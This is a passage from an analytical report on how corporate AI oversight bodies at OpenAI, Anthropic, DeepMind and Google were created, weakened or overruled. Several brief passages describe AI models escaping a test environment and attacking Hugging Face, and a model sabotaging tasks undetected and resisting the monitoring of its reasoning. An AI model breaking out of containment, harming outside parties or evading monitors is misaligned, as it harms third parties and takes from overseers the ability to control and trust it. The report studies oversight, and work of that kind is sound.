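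DeepMind's leaders then sought a stronger safeguard, negotiating with Google for years over a separate legal structure on the grounds that no single company should control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind's position was close to the reverse of the OpenAI board's. Its leaders had practical power because they had scarce skills and loyal researchers, but Google owned the laboratory and paid for its work. They could have threatened to leave together, as OpenAI's staff did two years later, though no rival was publicly offering to hire the whole laboratory.

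DeepMind's health business had a more visible overseer. In 2016 the company appointed a panel of Independent Reviewers to examine its work with British hospitals, including Streams, an app that alerts doctors to patients with acute kidney injury. The panel published annual reports in 2017 and 2018. In the first, it criticised DeepMind's original data-sharing agreement with the Royal Free, a London hospital trust, as unclear. That summer the British data protection regulator ruled that the trust had broken the law by giving DeepMind the records of about 1.6 million patients. In the second report, the panel pressed DeepMind to explain its business model and its links to Google.

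In November 2018 DeepMind announced that the Streams team would move to Google, and the panel that reviewed DeepMind Health was wound down. Google didn't have to dispute any of the panel's findings, because DeepMind Health was ceasing to exist as a separate business. Microsoft could similarly have hired OpenAI's staff and left the nonprofit board with very little to govern. A charter therefore has to protect an oversight body from dissolution and also cover what happens if the company moves the work elsewhere.

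The advisory council that Google announced in March 2019 was the shortest-lived of these bodies. Google invited eight outsiders, who were to meet four times that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one of them, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigration. Another member withdrew. Google cancelled the council nine days after announcing it, before it had met. As at OpenAI, employees with no formal say strongly influenced the outcome, though here they objected to a member of the body rather than to anything it had done. Google could have replaced James or waited for the anger to pass, but it had made no commitment that prevented it from dissolving the council.

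### Teams that managers can reorganise

Safety teams are even easier to close. Most do research or test models, so they are not quite oversight bodies like a board or council, but they produce much of the evidence those bodies need. A team with its own leader can also raise an objection that specialists scattered across the company may not.

By the end of 2023 OpenAI had three safety teams. Safety Systems worked on releasing current models safely, Superalignment studied how to keep AI that surpasses humans in line with human intentions, and Preparedness assessed the dangers of new models, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). OpenAI had promised Superalignment a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, both resigned in May 2024, and Leike complained publicly that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. OpenAI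 then dissolved the team, ten months after announcing it. Within weeks OpenAI announced the Safety and Security Committee, initially with Altman among its leaders, according to Morris (2024) in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*.

OpenAI disbanded two more teams. The AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether OpenAI and the wider world were prepared for more powerful AI, ended in October 2024 when its leader, Miles Brundage, left. The mission alignment team, set up in September 2024 to promote the company's stated purpose, lasted until early 2026. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that its seven employees moved to other teams and that its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reported that Achiam had left the company by August 2026, as had Johannes Heidecke,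 the head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams.

Whether OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team is disputed. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, a few weeks after OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin (2026) repeated the report in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* without first asking OpenAI for comment, according to a note later added to the article.

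Both accounts say that senior specialists are responsible for separate dangers. The Financial Times reported that these specialists work inside existing teams, and Constantin's article treats this as undisputed. The accounts disagree about whether this arrangement still amounts to a Preparedness team. Constantin worries that no single team now sees all the risks together, while OpenAI would presumably answer that Jain does. Before the dispute, OpenAI had not publicly named the executive in charge of this work, so an outsider could not have known whom to ask.

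OpenAI closed three teams with long-term safety missions in less than two years, which suggests that a team's founding announcement is a poor guide to how long it will last. There can be good reasons for such changes. Specialists who sit with the people building a model may hear about problems earlier than a separate team would. Nobody appears to have lost a job over the Preparedness changes, and people also resign for ordinary reasons.

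### The well-being council and adult mode

OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI had less formal power than any board. The company introduced it on 14 October 2025 in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), which asked members to offer advice, raise questions and help define healthy AI use for people of all ages. Hours later, Altman announced that ChatGPT would offer erotic conversations to adults.

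OpenAI briefed the council on this "adult mode" in January 2026, and the members unanimously objected. They argued that it could make users emotionally dependent and that children would get around the age checks. One member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", referring to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with ChatGPT. OpenAI had already told the members it intended to go ahead despite their concerns. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode* summarises the Wall Street Journal investigation that reported these details.

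In early March OpenAI postponed the launch of adult mode but insisted it was still coming. Later that month the Financial Times reported that the company had shelved the plan indefinitely. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) attributes the retreat to pressure from staff, investors and advisors.

It is hard to tell how much the council contributed. Investors and employees had also objected. The age-detection system had at times mistaken about 12% of minors for adults, which could have exposed millions of teenagers to the feature. OpenAI also said it wanted to focus on other products. Any of these reasons might have been enough. Most likely, the council's unanimous objection added weight to complaints from investors and employees, whom OpenAI found harder to ignore. If so, practical power helped an overseer here, but the feature was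 one the company could drop without much damage to its main business.

### How long each body lasted

| Body | Founding promise | Who ended or overruled it | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, as it stood in November 2023 | Govern all of OpenAI in the interest of its mission | Employees and Microsoft forced a settlement; three of the four directors left | The dismissal held for four days |
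| DeepMind's ethics board | Oversee Google's use of DeepMind's technology | Unknown | Promised in 2014; Google never announced its members |
| DeepMind's proposed separate legal structure | Keep powerful AI out of a single company's control | Google ended the talks | Never created; talks over by 2021 |
| DeepMind Health's Independent Reviewers | Examine the health business and publish findings | The panel closed when the business moved to Google | About two years, 2016–2018 |
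| Google's external advisory council | Advise Google on difficult questions about AI | Google, after protests by employees | Nine days in 2019 |
| OpenAI's Superalignment team | Work out how to control AI that surpasses humans | OpenAI, after both leaders resigned | Ten months, 2023–2024 |
| OpenAI's AGI Readiness team | Advise on preparedness for more powerful AI | OpenAI, when its leader left | Until October 2024 |
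| OpenAI's mission alignment team | Promote the company's stated mission | OpenAI moved its staff to other teams | About 16 months, 2024–2026 |
| OpenAI's Preparedness team | Assess dangerous capabilities in new models | OpenAI, according to the Financial Times; OpenAI denies it | From 2023; its end in July 2026 is disputed |
| OpenAI's well-being council | Advise on healthy use of AI | OpenAI rejected its objection in January 2026, then shelved the feature in March | Formed in October 2025; no reported closure |

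## Who appoints the overseers: Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

A company can make an oversight body more agreeable by changing its members, which usually attracts less attention than dissolving it. An overseer who knows this has a reason to agree with management even if nobody makes a threat, and a chief executive who fills the vacancies can pick people who would have agreed anyway. OpenAI's board kept its legal powers through November 2023 but lost three of the four directors who had used them.

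Anthropic created its Long-Term Benefit Trust in 2023 to take part of the choice of directors away from ordinary shareholders. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* argues that directors of a normal company are pushed towards shareholders' financial interests because shareholders elect them and can remove or sue them, and because companies often pay them in shares. The general public has no vote, and Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation doesn't give the public a way to hold directors to account. The trust was meant to act as a different kind of shareholder, with votes but almost no money at stake.

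### How the trust works

The trust holds a special class of shares, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the directors. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who designed and drafted the arrangement as Anthropic's outside lawyers, describe it in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. The trust would first elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic reached fundraising milestones. Anthropic phased in this power because it wanted time to correct an experimental structure and thought that young companies often work best with few people to consult. It promised the trust a majority within four years. By July 2026, according to Yoshino and Lemos, the trust's appointees held a majority, about a year before the deadline.

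Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the serving trustees have elected new ones, each for a one-year term. This is close to what Schuett and colleagues recommend for ethics boards. The trustees must consult the directors and the chief executive about appointments and consider their views, but management has no veto. The trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic.

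Between elections, the trust has fairly little formal power. Anthropic must give it advance notice of certain actions that could significantly change the company or its business, but does not need its consent. A trustee who objects can argue with the directors or persuade the other trustees to replace some of them. The trustees can also request any information reasonably suited to the trust's purpose, though Anthropic may refuse in some cases, for example to protect customers' confidential information.

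The trust is also unusual in who can enforce it in court. Most trusts have beneficiaries, such as a couple's grandchildren, who can sue trustees who neglect them. Anthropic's is a "purpose trust", which Delaware law allows to have a purpose instead of beneficiaries. Morley and colleagues explain that Anthropic can enforce its terms, as can groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough. Both would have a clear motive to sue trustees who were too cautious, but trustees who were too lax would have less to fear, since the people they had failed would mostly be outside the company.

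The trust shares Anthropic's purpose of developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Like the directors, the trustees must also consider shareholders' profits and the people Anthropic affects. Almost any decision about a model could satisfy a duty this broad, so the trust depends heavily on who the trustees are.

### The people it has chosen

The first trustees were Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation; Kanika Bahl, head of the charity Evidence Action; Neil Buddy Shah, head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organisation; and Zach Robinson, interim head of the charity Effective Ventures US. Shah still chaired the trust when Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026.

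Three newer trustees have joined him. According to Anthropic's announcement of his appointment, Richard Fontaine has worked at the National Security Council and the State Department. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar is a former justice of the California Supreme Court, and Ben Bernanke is a former chair of the Federal Reserve. The trust has five seats, so if all three are still serving, at most one of the other founding trustees can remain.

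The trust has chosen board members including Jay Kreps, co-founder of the software company Confluent; Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. Hastings is now the lead independent director. Narasimhan sits on the board's safety and risk committee with Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, which carries a Reuters report on the filing.

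These people are eminent, but few have spent their careers on the dangers of AI. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body. In a statement Anthropic published, its president, Daniela Amodei, defended the choice of Narasimhan by pointing out that he had overseen the development and approval of more than 35 new medicines in a heavily regulated industry. A drug company's chief executive has probably seen trials delay a profitable product, which is useful experience for this job. But a director who can't judge the technical evidence has to rely on Anthropic's staff to explain it, and a trustee has the same difficulty when choosing directors.

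The trust's appointments are the visible part of its record. The trustees also advise the board and management on AI's benefits and risks, according to Anthropic, but they do so privately, as they presumably could when they disagree with management. Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers mention any duty for the trustees to publish their reasons. Outsiders therefore can't tell from an appointment whether management wanted that director or preferred someone else.

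### How shareholders can override the trust

Anthropic left several ways to change the trust, one of which does not need the trustees' agreement. Morley and colleagues describe them as they stood in 2023.

| Who must agree to the change | Trustees' consent needed? | When available |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees and shareholders | Yes | At any time |
| Trustees and directors | Yes | Until the trust could elect a majority of the board |
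| A supermajority of shareholders | No | At any time, but the required majority grows |

The second route presumably closes because trustees who choose most of the directors would in effect be making an agreement with themselves. The third has worried critics most. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, objected that shareholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had not published the details. It argued that Anthropic had never publicly shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. Its evidence was mostly the lawyers' own description and the lack of a published agreement. This justifies suspicion but doesn't show that the trust is powerless, because a supermajority of shareholders can be very hard to assemble.

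Yoshino and Lemos credit Anthropic with doing more than many of its peers but say the trust operates in "near-total opacity". They object that the agreement is unpublished, that trustees serve one-year terms, and that shareholders keep "little-understood powers" to override them. They would prefer fixed, staggered terms, with removal only for cause.

Anthropic explained most of these choices in 2023, before the critics wrote. It called the trust an experiment and said companies rarely get such a structure right on the first try. It described the override as a "failsafe" in case the experiment went wrong, and said the majority required to use it would rise as the trust gained power and Anthropic gained experience. The lawyers add that the override protects shareholders' interests, and that one-year terms mean trustees are often re-evaluated by their peers.

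The case for some kind of override is good. Without one, five people whom nobody outside the trust could remove would choose most of the board of a very powerful company, and they might turn out to be foolish or corrupt. One-year terms also seem less harmful than they first appear, because the other trustees, not management, decide on renewal. A lone dissenter is still exposed, since colleagues who find that trustee difficult can wait a few months for the term to end and not renew it.

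The reply on secrecy is weaker, because if the trust is an experiment, that is a reason to publish its terms so that outsiders can judge how it is going. In 2023, Anthropic referred only to "sufficiently large supermajorities" and gave no percentages. Some documents were available to anyone who asked. Willison (2026), a software developer, found that the AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman had obtained Anthropic's certificates of incorporation from the State of Delaware and shared them online. They show, for instance, that Anthropic's stated purpose in 2021 was the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and that later versions replaced this with humanity's long-term benefit. But the certificates do not include the trust agreement, which is a separate document.

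### What the share offering changed

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. It sold 980 million shares at $83 each, according to Financer's *Anthropic IPO*. A public listing could easily have weakened the trust, because public shareholders can organise, complain to the press and vote for directors who promise higher profits. Anthropic prevented most of this by giving these shareholders little to vote on.

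Anthropic's prospectus describes five classes of shares, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The public buys Class A, which carries one vote per share. The trust keeps Class T and continues to elect most of the board. According to thezvi, Google and Amazon hold Class N, which gives them no vote except where the law requires one. Employees other than the founders hold Class E, which lets them vote on a narrow set of issues. A single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters and belongs to Founder LLC, which seven of Anthropic's founders control.

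The founders therefore decide most ordinary shareholder votes, including elections for the board seats that the trust doesn't fill. Each of the seven has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four can direct it (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). Two of them are Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who chairs the board. Weinberg and Pau (2026) first reported the plan in August, in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, and their sources described it as protection from outside shareholders.

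If an override counts votes as ordinary matters do, outside investors can't reach even a simple majority without the founders, which protects the trust from those investors. But thezvi reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. In that case, Anthropic's own managers and staff, whose work the trust exists to check, would be best placed to save it or end it.

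The founders also have a lot of money at stake. According to prospectus figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each held between 241 and 246 million Class A shares, including some options. Each holding is worth roughly $20bn at the offer price. If a delayed release cut the share price by 5%, each founder would lose about $1bn on paper. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which reduces the personal loss to about $200m. The pledge weakens the financial motive but does not remove it, since a founder may also want the charities to have more.

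According to thezvi, employees' Class E votes depend almost entirely on how many shares they have pledged to charity. This gives more say to people who have given up some of their own gains, and may make employees less likely to vote against the trust for financial reasons. It does little to deter employees who sincerely believe that a cautious board is wrong.

Because the trust can elect most of the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and doesn't need a fully independent committee to nominate directors and oversee governance. KSL reports that Anthropic used this exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee. The trustees must already consult management when they choose new trustees. Amodei's seat doesn't let her choose the directors the trust elects, but it gives an executive another way to influence who oversees the company.

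The founders' control could eventually end. If fewer than three founders remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class F and Class E shares disappear. The board would then divide into three groups serving three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover. The trust would face less competition for control, and thezvi expects it to run Anthropic. That may be many years away, and the decisions about AI that worry people most may come sooner.

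### If investors, staff and suppliers all objected

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust itself can't dismiss Dario Amodei. A majority of the board normally could, for example if the directors appointed by the trust decided that a new model was too dangerous to release and he disagreed. One critic has suggested that an unpublished agreement with investors might prevent this. If no such obstacle exists, the directors would start with about as much legal authority as OpenAI's directors had in 2023.

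These directors would be much better protected from investors. Public shareholders could sell their shares but couldn't vote the directors out. A lawsuit would also be difficult, because Anthropic warned buyers in its prospectus that it might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose. The company wouldn't need new money immediately either. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that it had $112.4bn in cash and $19.3bn in short-term investments on 30 June 2026. It made a small operating profit in the second quarter.

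Anthropic would find it harder to resist its cloud suppliers. It has promised to spend $111bn with Google, $110bn with Amazon and $31bn with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the computing. The Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes, put all of Anthropic's cloud agreements at around $450bn over seven to ten years. That averages $45bn to $64bn a year, so Anthropic's reserves in June would have covered two to three years of payments with no revenue. The reserves would last less than two years if total computing commitments are roughly $800bn, as thezvi estimates, and are spread over the same period.

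Delaying one model would not come close to exhausting these reserves, because Anthropic could keep selling its older models, but a long halt to the whole business might. The suppliers would also have reason to hesitate before cutting Anthropic off, since they would put one of their largest contracts at risk. Because Anthropic has three big suppliers, none has quite as much leverage over it as Microsoft had over OpenAI. But if all three refused to provide computing at once, the directors could do little except go to court.

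The greatest threat to the directors is that the founders and staff could leave for a rival. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026. Microsoft expected to spend roughly $25bn to absorb OpenAI's 770 employees, and at the same price per person, absorbing Anthropic's would cost about $172bn. That makes a rescue of the whole workforce unlikely, but a rival might need only a few hundred researchers to continue the work. The listing also means that employees, once they are free to sell, can resign and keep the value of the shares they already own, whereas OpenAI's staff feared that theirs would become worthless.

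OpenAI's employees had to threaten to resign because they had no vote. On thezvi's reading, Anthropic's employees and founders could vote to overrule the trust, which would be slower but less damaging to the company. The threat of a vote might be enough to make the directors back down.

The directors' best chance would be to win over some of the staff and founders who opposed them. Many of Anthropic's staff joined because they worry about AI, and clear evidence that a model was dangerous would probably persuade some of them. The founders have stayed united since they left OpenAI in 2020, but they direct the Class F share by majority vote. If overruling the trust requires that share, the directors would need four of the seven founders to refuse. Four could plausibly refuse if the directors wanted a delay of a few months. That is much less plausible if the directors wanted to dismiss Dario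 Amodei, since he and his sister hold two of the seven votes.

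## Who can stop a release: OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), a committee of the nonprofit's board, can directly halt a model release, even where the company's own risk rules would allow it. OpenAI has promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the SSC will keep this power. None of the bodies described so far has such clear power over models, and Anthropic's trust can affect a release only through the directors it elects. However, the SSC works in private, and its role in most decisions is unknown.

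### The path to a release

Staff first test a new model for dangerous abilities in biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI research, and compare the results with the safety thresholds in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The testers probably can't block a launch themselves, but nobody above them can judge the model without their results.

The results go to OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, the framework makes this group responsible for deciding which threats to consider, whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. If the group finds the safeguards too weak, that amounts to a decision against release. But because the group is internal, management can presumably overrule it, and outsiders might never find out.

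OpenAI's executives run the for-profit company, a public benefit corporation, and can hold a model back for any reason. The company's board of directors can overrule them, either to block a release or to allow one.

The SSC is part of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. A contract with the for-profit company gives the committee the right to approve or reject safety decisions. If it rejects one, the company's executives and directors can't go ahead without breaking the contract.

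Only the foundation's full board, which includes Altman, has authority over the SSC. The board gave the committee its powers in a written resolution in September 2024, so it can presumably narrow those powers or replace the members. The board can also stop a release itself, since it appoints and removes the for-profit company's directors.

A release needs approval at each of these stages, so any one of them can delay it, at least for a time, which favours caution. But the early stages shape what later reviewers see. If the Safety Advisory Group concludes that a model falls below a threshold, the SSC is free to disagree, though its part-time members would need some reason to doubt the company's specialists.

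### How the committee got its powers

When OpenAI founded the SSC in 2024, chief executive Sam Altman was a member and the committee could only make recommendations to the full board, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model*. Altman was therefore helping to oversee his own launches, and the committee had no power to stop them.

The committee spent its first 90 days reviewing OpenAI's safety practices. That September the company adopted its recommendations, which included independent oversight, and Altman left the committee. Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other members were Adam D'Angelo, who had voted to dismiss Altman ten months earlier; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. One of their first tasks was to review the safety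 tests of OpenAI's o1 model.

The board could still have undone all this with another vote, but the committee's position became more secure because OpenAI wanted to restructure. The nonprofit is a Delaware corporation headquartered in California, and the attorneys general of both states supervise charities. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, began a review in October 2024, when the restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. A year later, OpenAI had dropped that part, and both states agreed not to object in exchange for a list of commitments.

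The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises one set. The fuller text is OpenAI's memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). Its main provisions on the SSC are these:

- The committee can require safety measures "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even where OpenAI's risk thresholds would permit the release.
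- It has "an effective approval right" over the for-profit company's actions on safety and security, under a contract that OpenAI must show to the attorney general.
- On those subjects the for-profit company's directors must "consider only the Mission", which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee's chair may not be a director of the for-profit company, but can attend all its board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

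Kolter told O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. They added a requirement that OpenAI notify California before it makes any material change to the SSC's authority, so someone outside the company would know if the committee lost those powers. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute about it.

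This is a duty to give notice, and the attorneys general have no explicit veto. The foundation's board could still turn the SSC back into an advisory group if it were willing to face two state officials who had relied on its promise. The board may likewise give up, after 21 days' notice, the special class of shares through which the foundation controls the for-profit company. Kolter's seat has little protection, since the memorandum names him as chair only at the time of the restructuring.

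The approval right is also vague. Under the memorandum it must be "consistent with current practice", but OpenAI had never described that practice in public, and it has not published the contract either. Not For Private Gain points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows what the company counts as a safety or security decision. A launch with a known hacking risk surely qualifies, but it is unclear whether a contract with the Pentagon does. The campaign asks whether the SSC reviewed the one OpenAI signed.

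### How independent its members are

Kolter has no vote at the for-profit company and therefore no duty to its investors. The three other original members sit on both boards. According to Not For Private Gain, the two boards had the same members in September 2026, except for Kolter.

These directors must disregard investors' interests when deciding safety questions, whichever board they are sitting on. On other questions they have to consider those interests a good deal, particularly as OpenAI reportedly plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Switching between the two takes some discipline. The memorandum's remedy is annual training in the directors' duties, taught by outside lawyers and the for-profit company's own compliance chief.

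The foundation is a large shareholder, with a stake worth about $130bn at the time of the restructuring, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025), and close to $200bn by the following September. If a delayed release cut the company's value by 5%, the foundation would lose about $10bn that it could otherwise give away. Strictly, the directors may not weigh this loss, because the rule excludes the interests of every stockholder. But a director could believe that $10bn for medical research would do humanity more good than another month of tests, and it would be hard to show that this belief had affected a vote.

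The committee may also lack staff. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode, told O'Brien in November 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", especially if Kolter's group could hire staff. Ten months later, Calvin and his co-authors at Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation had anyone working on oversight, though it had hired several people to give away money. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the for-profit company "ensures safety". He was answering a question about research staff, so he may not have meant to describe the SSC's role.

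The for-profit company must supply the foundation with the staff and services it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. Lack of money therefore can't explain a shortage of either. If the SSC has no staff of its own, this is most likely because the foundation hasn't insisted on it.

### Paul Christiano joins

In September 2026 OpenAI added Paul Christiano to the foundation's board and the SSC. Christiano, one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, was on OpenAI's technical staff from 2017 to 2021. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that he is only a non-voting observer on the for-profit company's board. He therefore appears to be the second foundation-only director that the agreements required OpenAI to name by late October. If the original four members have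 all stayed, three of the SSC's five members still sit on both boards.

In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He offered these figures to convey his beliefs, not as the output of a model. He reasoned that AI may soon automate AI research, with each generation of models speeding up work on the next. Companies also train their models to earn as much reward as possible, which could lead the models to evade human control and hide that they have done so. He didn't think OpenAI or the rest of the industry was on track to make the risk acceptable, but he joined the board because he thought OpenAI could reduce it significantly if it "rises to the occasion".

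Christiano strengthens the SSC in two ways. He can question OpenAI's researchers about technical evidence on roughly equal terms, which was mostly Kolter's job before he joined. And if he resigned because OpenAI had ignored the committee, the safety researchers it hopes to hire would hear about it, which gives the company more reason not to overrule the committee. However, he has only one vote, and it is unclear from his record when he would vote to block a release.

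He also advises the US government on technology, Raj reported. The government has been working on a process for reviewing AI models before release, so his two roles could conflict. He could learn as an SSC member of a weakness that OpenAI had not yet disclosed to officials, or learn as an adviser what officials thought of a rival's model. He would presumably have to recuse himself from some work in one role or the other. His statement mentions neither the government post nor any recusals.

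Christiano asked the public to judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The SSC does poorly by that standard because very little of its work is visible from outside.

### Two formal delays

In November 2025 Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the SSC had ever halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential. But at the trial of Musk's lawsuit in May 2026, he testified that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He added that the committee had caused other delays by asking for more information before its final review. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, reports that he also said there had been no pushback.

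This is the best evidence that the SSC has affected a release, and it shows that the committee doesn't approve everything it receives. Neither the models nor the length of the delays is public, so it is unclear how much the delays set OpenAI back. Management would have had little reason to refuse an extra week of tests on a minor model, but its acceptance would mean much more if the committee had held back a flagship product for two months while a rival launched.

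Kolter's use of the word "request" also matters a little, because a committee with an approval right doesn't need to request anything. He may just have been polite, or the SSC may prefer to persuade executives and keep its veto in reserve. Most boards work that way, and it often serves them well, but it means nobody has yet seen the veto hold up in a real dispute.

### The stops and delays of 2026

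AI companies held back models or halted work several times in 2026. A dash in the table leaves the point open.

| Company | What it stopped or delayed | Body that decided | Evidence | Is the evidence public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release; launched a safer version of Mythos in June | — | The model's hacking abilities | — |
| OpenAI | Slowed work on Astra in August | Company announcement; no body named | Internal tests could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities | In part, in the safety documents published at launch |
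| OpenAI | Paused some training for two weeks, announced in August | Company announcement; no body named | The Hugging Face incident and the Astra tests | In part, in a later technical report on the incident |
| OpenAI | Paused training again in September | — | — | — |
| OpenAI | Chose not to release GPT-6.1 Astra | — | Safety concerns | — |
| Anthropic | Paused some training environments | — | — | — |
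| Meta | Delayed a Muse model | — | — | — |

The Astra decisions are the best documented. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* reported that OpenAI would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as the Preparedness Framework required. OpenAI also paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and told the White House about the delay.

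Eleven days later OpenAI announced it had paused parts of its training for two weeks. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) called it the first time OpenAI had paused development over safety. The largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, stayed on hold, while smaller runs and product work continued. OpenAI said its new controls would add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training.

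OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing Astra on 3 September, 27 days after saying it would slow down. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was better behaved than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, monitors flagged Astra for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. But Astra was harder to monitor. It had more control over its written reasoning, which OpenAI reads for signs of trouble, and it could sometimes sabotage a task undetected when testers told it to.

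Reasonable people could disagree about whether to release such a model, because its behaviour may look better partly because the monitoring has become worse. An independent committee would be very useful for this decision. The overview does not mention the SSC, so readers can't tell whether its members debated the point, asked for changes or voted.

Later that month OpenAI decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

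### What the stops show

In 2026, OpenAI delayed its most capable model and paused its largest training run while competing with Anthropic for customers and preparing to sell shares. These cases count against the strong sceptical claim that a company will never restrain itself when restraint is expensive. Altman wrote that OpenAI had always promised to act if capabilities were "outstripping the pace of safety and alignment", and to some extent it did.

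A weaker version of the argument still holds. The pauses were short, and OpenAI had motives beyond the risk itself. Its models had just attacked another company, so it faced angry officials and worried customers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Such pressure is useful while it lasts, but it tends to come after a visible accident, and an oversight body is most needed before one.

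Anthropic, by contrast, argued that August that its most capable models would not require a pause if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. That may well be right, since a company with better safeguards has less need to pause, but a company that didn't want to pause would argue the same thing. Counting pauses is therefore a poor way to compare the two companies. Toner, the former OpenAI director, made a related point when she welcomed OpenAI's pause. She said what matters is whether a laboratory takes enough time to meet a reasonable safety standard.

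The cases show much less about the committees. In the documented cases, a company announced its own decision, and nobody has reported an oversight body refusing a launch that executives wanted. There are at least three possible explanations. The SSC may have pressed for the delays in private. Executives may have stopped because they expected the SSC to object, in which case the veto worked without anyone using it. Or they may have had their own reasons and would have stopped even without the SSC.

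Outsiders could not tell the three apart without knowing what management first proposed, what the committee asked for and what changed as a result. OpenAI could publish this a few months after each launch without revealing secrets about the model.

OpenAI could also weaken the SSC without changing its charter, by changing who supplies it with evidence. In October 2026 Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety employees whom OpenAI had just dismissed, wrote to the SSC and the Safety Advisory Group. One of them had worked on why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny leaking to the press, say they followed the company's norms at the time, and warn that their dismissal has left colleagues afraid to speak. This is one side of a dispute, and OpenAI may have had good grounds, but the SSC still depends on employees whom management can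 dismiss.

### Harm before release

A veto over releases comes too late for some dangers. During training and testing, a model may have tools and network access that let it act on the real world. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during a test. Thieves can also steal a model before its release, and employees may use a model inside the company for months before the public can, or even if the company never releases it.

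OpenAI's decision not to sell GPT-6.1 Astra did not alone determine whether its researchers could use the model. If Christiano is right that the most serious risk comes from AI that automates AI research, the most dangerous model could be one that a company uses internally but never sells.

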